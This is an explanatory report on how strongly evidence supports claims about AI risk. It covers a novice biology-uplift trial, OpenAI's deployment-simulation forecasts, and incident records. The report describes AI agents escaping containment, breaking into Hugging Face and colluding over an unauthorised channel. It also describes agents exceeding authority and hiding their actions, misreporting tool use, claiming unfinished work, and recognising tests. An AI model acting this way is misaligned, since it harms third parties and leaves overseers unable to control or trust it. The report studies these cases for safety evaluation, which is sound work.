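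### "No significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, the AI group would get a result at least this good by chance about 76% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect.

The confidence interval is more informative. The data are reasonably compatible with any risk ratio from 0.24, which would mean that AI cut the success rate by about three quarters, to 2.62, which would mean that AI raised it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

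The trial had so little power because the tasks proved much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected from expert advice and pilot tests. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the method used above, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group.

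To support the claim that AI gives novices no meaningful uplift, researchers would first have to say how much uplift counts as meaningful. If they chose a 50% increase in the success rate, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of success rates would need to lie below 1.5. This trial's interval extends well above that.

The trial did rule out some outcomes that experts had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people before the results came out, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group did, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%, so 27% was clearly too high for these participants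 and conditions.

However, the trial's result is consistent with the effect size that the forecasts implied (27% to 12%, a ratio of 2.25), which lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the tasks were, but the trial doesn't show whether they were also wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large outbreak caused by humans in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their estimates. A small revision seems reasonable because the result is so uncertain.

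### The estimate the researchers added later

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit on such a task was 85.5%.

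Pooling uses many more successes, and several versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. But this estimate should count for less than the registered outcome, because the researchers decided to pool the tasks after they knew how few people had succeeded. When an analysis isn't registered in advance, even careful researchers can choose from many reasonable options after seeing the results, and some will look more favourable than others by chance.

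The estimate of 1.4 is also for a single hypothetical task, whereas the main outcome required people to complete three. For the three core tasks together, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site reports approximately this interval right after the 5% and 7% success rates, without explaining that it comes from the later model. The interval from the registered analysis is considerably wider.

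Another later analysis divided the tasks into 22 steps and compared the share of each group that reached each step. The AI group's share was larger for 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people to get started and make progress, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few persistent people in one group can put it ahead on many steps at once.

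### How far the result applies

The trial supports roughly this claim: "In mid-2025, access to leading AI models without safety classifiers did not measurably increase the share of novices who completed three laboratory tasks within eight weeks, although the trial could easily have missed a twofold increase." Several of these conditions affect how the result applies to misuse.

The classifiers that companies use to block dangerous biology requests were switched off, so participants may have received more help than ordinary users would. Other conditions could have made AI look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and no access to outside tools built around the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. Hong and colleagues warn against treating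 the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial covered a single threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The researchers therefore caution against concluding that people who succeeded could carry out a whole project on their own.

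Several things could explain why models that beat experts on benchmarks gave novices so little measurable help. Experts phrase benchmark questions precisely, while novices have to work out what to ask. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis of the AI group's conversations and notebooks by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The researchers looked at molecular cloning, which began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 used a workable combination of materials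 and method, and 12 people succeeded.

If 56 people had good plans, only 21% of them managed the practical work. If only 29 had good plans, 41% of them managed it, and lack of manual skill explains less of the failure. The 41% figure may overstate how well novices in general would do the practical work, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the analysis suggests that better advice could have led to more successes.

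Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. By early November 2026, however, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appeared to have been published. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published that month, tests newer models on 100 tasks that involve interpreting experimental data, but it is a benchmark, not a trial with people.

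### Righetti's case for regular trials

Luca Righetti, who was a senior author on the Active Site trial, argues in a post for METR, his employer, that researchers should run similar trials about every six months. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer rely on those benchmarks alone to rule out danger. But a rigorous trial takes many weeks, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial.

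Righetti therefore proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release, while separate trials check whether the scores are a good guide to what people can do. He limits this to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on copies that other people have already downloaded. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since safeguards take months to build.

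He thinks the main obstacle is finding capable staff. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to his figures for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it took a team of four more than a year. He thinks experience would shorten this, and that adding another model to a trial would be fairly easy once the participants are there. That is true if participants can choose among models, as they did in 2025, but comparing two models would require separate groups, each large enough to detect a difference.

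Righetti is an author of the trial and so has a stake in the method, but his argument for checking benchmarks is strong. Zhang and colleagues' results and the Active Site trial suggest very different effects of AI on novices, and more benchmark scores won't show which is the better guide to laboratory work. One trial isn't enough to show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores, so researchers would need several, with models of different ability.

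Repeating the 2025 trial unchanged might not help much. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, whose median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. Even if the rate without AI were only 5%, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 2,200 people in each group. A repeat of the original size would probably detect an uplift of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a result that would matter for policy, but it would miss most smaller ones. Researchers could learn more from the same number of people by preregistering progress through the steps as the main outcome, but they would then have to show how that progress relates to completing the work.

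### Should the trials test experts instead?

Some critics of novice trials argue that uplift for experts matters more. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a better model long before novices do, and a novice trial would then give a late warning. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher.

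The main argument for studying novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose a country has 1,500 people without biology training for every person with a doctorate in the subject, and the same tiny fraction of each group wants to cause mass harm. The two groups would pose an equal risk only if an expert attacker were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. A gap that large is plausible while novices have almost no chance of success, but it becomes less plausible as AI improves their chances. Both groups therefore seem worth studying, and a finding of little uplift for novices doesn't show that the overall risk is low.

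Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, and their experience varies so much that two small groups could differ greatly by chance. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. Researchers then compare each person's two results, so differences in experience matter much less. But the tasks have to be equally difficult, and what someone learns from the first mustn't help with the second.

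Success is also harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and research with dangerous uses needs closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs for expert trials now. A pilot with a handful of experts can show whether the tasks and measures work, though it is too small to show how much AI helps.

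## Real conversations and incidents

Trials with people cover a few tasks that researchers choose in advance. They can't show how often a chatbot lies to its users, or writes something its developer forbids, when people can ask for anything. Developers can measure this in records of real conversations, but a new model has no such records until its release.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for narrowing this gap, called deployment simulation. The company has an unreleased model reply to the openings of past conversations and counts how often the replies go wrong. It can check this forecast by repeating the count after release, which a developer usually can't do with a benchmark score.

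### How OpenAI makes a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
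3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company isn't yet tracking.
4. For each tracked behaviour, the researchers freeze the instructions for a grader, which is a language model that labels replies. The grader then labels the new model's replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the results.

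For each behaviour,

forecast rate = replies the grader flags / replies the new model writes.

If the new model writes a million replies and the grader flags 17 of them for harassment, the forecast is 1.7 per 100,000. The error compares the forecast r₁ with the rate r₂ that the researchers observe after release:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2, so overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally. The researchers add a small correction to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

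The study tracked 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviours, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were blind to the results but not made entirely in advance.

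### Three registered hypotheses

The researchers also registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulation forecasts rates better than assuming they stay where they were with the previous model | Not supported: better for 11 of 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66) |
| Simulation forecasts rates better than a set of difficult prompts | Better for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but not a confirmatory result |
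| No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies | Consistent with the data: the audit found none |

The failure in the top row matters most, because assuming no change takes no effort. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of 1.5 across its forecasts, but the published figures for GPT-5.4 give about the same median error for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. As with the Active Site trial, a high p-value shows only that this test found no advantage for simulation, not that the two methods are equally good.

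The result also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The registered test scores a forecast by how probable it makes the observed counts, so a miss on a frequent behaviour worsens the score far more than a similar miss on a rare one. For invented facts, simulation forecast a rate of 127 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 322 and the previous model's rate was 268. Simulation scored worse than the previous model's rates overall, and its shortfall on this one behaviour was larger than its total shortfall. The researchers had recorded the previous rate as 74 by mistake, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

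Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes the assumption of no change hard to improve on. Simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. Their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. However, a developer can't sort behaviours into these groups until after the release.

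For the second hypothesis, the competitor was Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set of real user prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the researchers converted the failure rates into forecasts by fitting a line for each behaviour relating three earlier models' scores to their observed rates. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error in these forecasts, which made the competitor stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. They therefore advise against treating the result as confirmatory, even though the p-value is still below 0.05.

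The third hypothesis relies on the researchers' assumption that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. They sampled about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and the probability of it appearing at least ten times is more than 99%.

Only one success supports this assumption. A behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which did arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. The audit later found this behaviour in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and the audit might miss a subtler behaviour that occurs just as often.

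### The 21-fold error

Calculator hacking also produced the largest error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, so the forecast was off by a factor of about 21. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

An error this large could reverse a decision. If a company had a limit of 10 per 100,000 for some behaviour, a forecast of 1.7 would be well below it, even though the real rate was more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size restrict how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

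A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations after release. Any difference between the simulated replies and the real ones points to the environment, since the conversations come from the same period of use. They then compared the simulated replies with GPT-5.4's replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. Both simulations used the same model and environment, so a difference between them points to changed usage.

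Suppose the real rate of a behaviour is 20 per 100,000. The simulation gives 10 on the new model's own conversations and 8 on the old ones. The simulated environment lowers the estimate by a factor of 2 and the change in usage lowers it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast from the old conversations is too low by a factor of 2.5. The two errors can also cancel. If the simulation had given 20 on the old conversations, the forecast would have matched the real rate, even though each error was a factor of 2.

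For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. This is good news for the method, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict its users.

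Changes in usage had a small effect here but may have a larger one in other releases. These models came from one series and were released only months apart. A model with new tools could attract kinds of requests that no old conversation contains, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would work after such a change.

Even a perfect simulation would be predicting rates that change over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the instructions it gives the models during these periods, so the variation didn't come only from users. A forecast based on several months of conversations may therefore be less accurate than one based on the last few weeks.

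### Twelve out of 13

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

Each of the 13 cases is a kind of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Only four cases come from the blind test on GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective. If all 13 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 12 successes out of 13 would be about 64% to 99.8%. They probably aren't fully independent, because the same few kinds of content recur across the three releases.

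The comparison with Challenging Prompts rests on even fewer cases. The methods produced different results in only five of the 13, all in favour of simulation. Three of those five concerned extremism, for which Challenging Prompts had recorded no failures by any model, so it predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted that as wrong. This is a real weakness of a test set that models have saturated, but it leaves only two cases in which Challenging Prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction and simulation didn't.

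Simulation had no advantage when the changes were smaller. In the other 14 cases, it was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. A developer doesn't know before release how large a change will be, so the overall accuracy of 74% is closer to what it should expect for disallowed content.

### Can models recognise a replayed conversation?

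Replayed conversations should be hard for a model to recognise as tests, because everything up to the new reply comes from real use. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They collected transcripts of the model in real conversations, replayed conversations and various traditional tests, then asked separate copies of it to classify each one as ordinary use or a test. They also used language models to search its chains of reasoning for mentions of an alignment test or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

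| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, replayed conversations are much closer to real ones than the alignment tests are. This is strong evidence that replaying conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test, at least for this model. The 5.4% for real conversations seems to come largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

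However, the gap between 5% and almost 100% needs careful reading, because the copies of GPT-5.2 were looking for signs of a test at the researchers' request. Like a probe, the classification shows that the information is available, but not that the model used it while answering. Some of the tests, such as the school mathematics exam AIME, were also obvious from their format, and recognising an exam question doesn't suggest that a model would behave deceptively.

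The rates from the chains of reasoning are more relevant to whether a model's suspicions affect its behaviour, but they vary widely between tests. The 26.8% is an average over 15 tests of whether models scheme. One test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, had a rate of 44%, while 13 of the 15 had rates of 4% or less. Models can also react to a test without writing about it, so the figures from every source may be too low.

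### What the forecasts leave out

The main forecasts apply to a filtered part of ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, employees' conversations and everything from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies in the remaining traffic therefore doesn't apply to a customer service agent that a bank runs through the API.

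The simulation also includes only one reply from the new model per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, so if the new model would have encouraged a user's delusion a little more with each reply, the simulation would show only the last increase. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring for these 20 behaviours, but less so for harms that build up over a long conversation.

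All of the rates depend on the graders. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is 10 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rate would be about 20 per 100,000. If the true rate then halved with a new model, the measured rate would fall by only a quarter, to about 15. The researchers use the same grader before and after release, so it makes the same kinds of mistakes in both the forecast and the measured rate. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulation predicted what the grader would flag, whether or not those flags were correct. Some behaviours, such as deliberate deception, are also hard to detect unless the grader can read an honest account of the model's reasoning.

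Very rare failures are mostly out of reach. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it even once would take about 30 million conversations. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a week would have about ten such failures every week.

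OpenAI puts the practical limit of simulation in its experiments at one case in 200,000 messages. It recommends using simulation alongside red teaming and other tests that look for rare, severe failures. Researchers could detect rarer failures in simulation by oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, much as they can use an unsafe version of a model to estimate how often rare harmful replies occur. Oversampling still wouldn't reveal a danger that arises only from new uses.

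### Replaying the work of AI agents

A chatbot's reply is mostly text, but an agent may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet hundreds of times in a single task. To replay such a task, a developer needs something that responds to each action. If the developer connects an unreleased model to live systems, the model can do real damage during a simulation meant only to predict it.

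Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. To test the simulation, they used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and asked a version of GPT-5.4 to pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones. It picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would produce.

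This shows that one judge couldn't tell the difference, and a better judge might. Checking whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour is more useful. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the simulated rates were close to the real ones, only just within the margins of error.

OpenAI has since used simulation for newer models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the observations of the new model going beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 also came from simulation, although the absolute rates remained low.

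The card gives a median error of 1.2 for the simulated environment, measured by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations. Replaying them leaves out changes in usage, so this figure isn't comparable to the median forecast error of 1.5. OpenAI also acknowledges that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Improving a method is sensible, but a developer that wants credit for a forecast has to keep the old version running until it can check the forecast.

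OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of reasoning. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that is harder to detect. The result is encouraging evidence about coding tasks at OpenAI, but it is safer to describe it as a drop in flags than as an equal drop in misbehaviour.

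### Can outsiders do this with public data?

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts because they don't have its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. OpenAI tested whether these older conversations could substitute for current ones by replaying about 100,000 of them with its newer models and comparing the results with its private data.

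For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with public WildChat data, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Public data is therefore informative about these models, but not enough to settle a close comparison.

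Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. They describe the predictions as surprisingly accurate, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000. But if the predicted rate is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 110 per 100,000, a range too wide for many release decisions.

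Replaying old conversations can still reveal new faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use, even though older models had written all the replies in the original chats. This is probably the best argument for using replay in auditing, since the auditors didn't need to design a prompt to elicit the fault.

Results were weakest for the six behaviours most closely related to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Their average error was about 37 times that of the other behaviours. A few extreme misses may account for much of this gap, since for the three newest models most behaviours had average errors below 3. Still, WildChat would be a poor basis for any claim about how an agent behaves at work, because it contains little that resembles such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two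 user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for replies that conceal uncertainty roughly tripled.

They then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to search for serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

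One interpretation is that everyday conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious interpretation, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In that case, the two methods agree because both measure a model's general quality, and we can infer little from their agreement about rare, serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which interpretation is right. If newer models do better on most tests, that alone would produce some agreement.

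This comparison calls for caution for other reasons too. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which may favour other OpenAI models. Using the older OpenAI model o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but both judges could share a bias. OpenAI checked WildChat only against its own private data, so nobody outside the other companies knows how well WildChat predicts misbehaviour by their models.

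### What incidents can refute

Deployment simulation uses a random sample of conversations, most of which contain nothing unusual, whereas people write incident reports when something has gone noticeably wrong. A single confirmed incident can refute a claim that something doesn't happen, as can a result from a constructed scenario. The incident is harder to dismiss because its consequences were real.

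In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days before reporting on how the agents behaved in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a post about the report, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents worked in separate test environments but shared information through a channel that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

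Before the incident, a developer might have claimed that its test environments keep models contained, or that agents with separate tasks won't work together against their operator's wishes. Both claims now need qualification. A developer that claims containment has to name the models and the environment, and give some reason to think the environment would contain them.

The incident doesn't show that ChatGPT is likely to attack other companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that the main one was an internal research model the company didn't intend to release. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure could drop by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

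That is useful evidence that the safeguards make a difference, but calculating the remaining rate of break-ins requires knowing the rate without them. A hundredfold reduction would leave one in 500 test runs if the model broke into infrastructure in 20% of runs without the safeguards, or one in 10,000 if it did so in 1%. Either rate would apply only to difficult hacking tasks, which are an unknown and probably small share of what customers ask for.

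The number of incidents is unclear. Counting each agent gives about 1,200, but the agents influenced one another, so their failures were far from independent. Counting the whole affair as one incident avoids this problem, but that count must be compared with the number of similar test campaigns that ended without trouble. Both counts need a denominator to give a rate.

### How incidents reach a list

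METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR adds cases as it finds them. Of the first 44, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

The catalogue supports existence claims well. In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and did something to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. But the catalogue doesn't show whether the 44 incidents came from closer to a million agent sessions, which would be a rate of 44 per million, or a billion, which would be 0.044 per million. It also leaves out some of what went wrong. METR found more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its own tests and included only the ones it considered most interesting.

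The way cases reach the list also distorts comparisons between companies. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Counting incidents by company would make Anthropic's agents look the worst behaved, but Anthropic may simply have published more detail. Ranking companies by this count would also penalize those that disclose more.

A similar problem affects METR's reassuring conclusion that routine monitoring could have caught every case in the catalogue. None of the listed agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so the conclusion holds for those cases, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to be listed. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

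### Why 10 in 122 isn't a deployment rate

Incident reports sometimes include a total number of runs, which looks like a denominator for an incident rate. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though in several cases people's vigilance prevented it.

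Ten in 122 is 8.2%. This is a correct descriptive claim about the 122 runs, but it isn't even a good estimate for any one of the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The overall figure depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. The share might have been around 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and would have been zero if AISI had left out both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

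The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full capabilities. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made success seem impossible without exceeding the task's limits. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay within those limits on the internet. Each of these conditions could have raised the rate. Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistaken instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

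The runs weren't independent either. One agent left messages and materials that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI identified belonged to a single sustained effort. A standard confidence interval for ten in 122 would run from about 4% to 15%, but it would be too narrow, because the formula assumes that no run affects another.

Even a precise rate for this test wouldn't be enough to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. As with the blackmail scenario, that also depends on how often such situations arise in real use, which nobody has measured. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other contexts and doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

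The ten runs still justify changes to how people test these models. AISI had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It now plans to require a specific justification each time it allows access, and to monitor tests while they run. It didn't need to know how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, because these precautions apply to the kind of test in which the behaviour occurred.

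Estimating how often agents misbehave when customers use them requires monitoring ordinary sessions, including the uneventful ones. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. If it published how many sessions it monitors and how many flags it confirms, outsiders could calculate a rate of detected misbehaviour. To estimate the true rate, they would also need to know how much misbehaviour the monitors miss. OpenAI could partly measure this by planting known examples among the sessions, but the monitors might do worse on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

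## Rules for matching a claim to its evidence

Even if OpenAI published a rate of detected misbehaviour, someone would still have to decide how strong a claim that rate justified. AI researchers usually make these decisions case by case. Medicine has explicit rules for them, and in 2026 several researchers proposed rules for AI.

### How medicine grades evidence

Many of the panels that write medical guidelines use GRADE, a system that Guyatt and colleagues set out in the BMJ in 2008. A panel collects the studies of a treatment and rates its confidence in the estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel then lowers the rating for any of five problems:

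- flaws in how the researchers ran the studies (risk of bias);
- unexplained differences between the studies' results (inconsistency);
- patients, treatments or outcomes unlike the ones in question (indirectness);
- too few patients or events to pin down the effect (imprecision);
- signs that some studies went unpublished because of their results (publication bias).

The panel can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

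Later GRADE guidance links these ratings to wording. Reviewers can write that a drug "reduces" strokes if confidence in the evidence is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate, and "may reduce" them if it is low. A panel applying GRADE to the Active Site trial would probably rate its evidence down for imprecision, and again for indirectness if the question was what trained attackers can do with newer models.

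GRADE keeps confidence in the evidence separate from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if, for example, the patients will otherwise die and the treatment might save them.

### A scale from hypothesis to application

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes a scale for scientific claims from AI-assisted research. Each higher level allows a stronger claim and requires more evidence.

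| Level | What researchers may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | AI proposed a possible mechanism | The idea is plausible and fits the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests with baselines and checks for leaked data |
| L2 | An experiment supports it in the system studied | Controls and statistics |
| L3 | Independent work supports it | Another laboratory, dataset or group of subjects |
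| L4 | The mechanism is causal | Deliberate changes to the suspected cause, with negative controls |
| L5 | It holds across conditions, within stated limits | Replication in several settings |
| L6 | It can support a practical use, such as a drug | Evidence of safety and effectiveness in that use |

Evidence E justifies claim C if

support(E, C) ≥ requirement(C).

Support for a claim consists of seven things, not a single number. These include how directly the test bears on the claim, whether anyone independent ran it, and whether there are failed cases. If a claim is too strong, the researcher considers weaker versions, discards those the evidence still doesn't justify, and keeps the strongest of the rest. A weaker version might cover fewer conditions or replace "demonstrated" with "possible". The researcher also names a stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support, which Li calls a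 paired non-claim.

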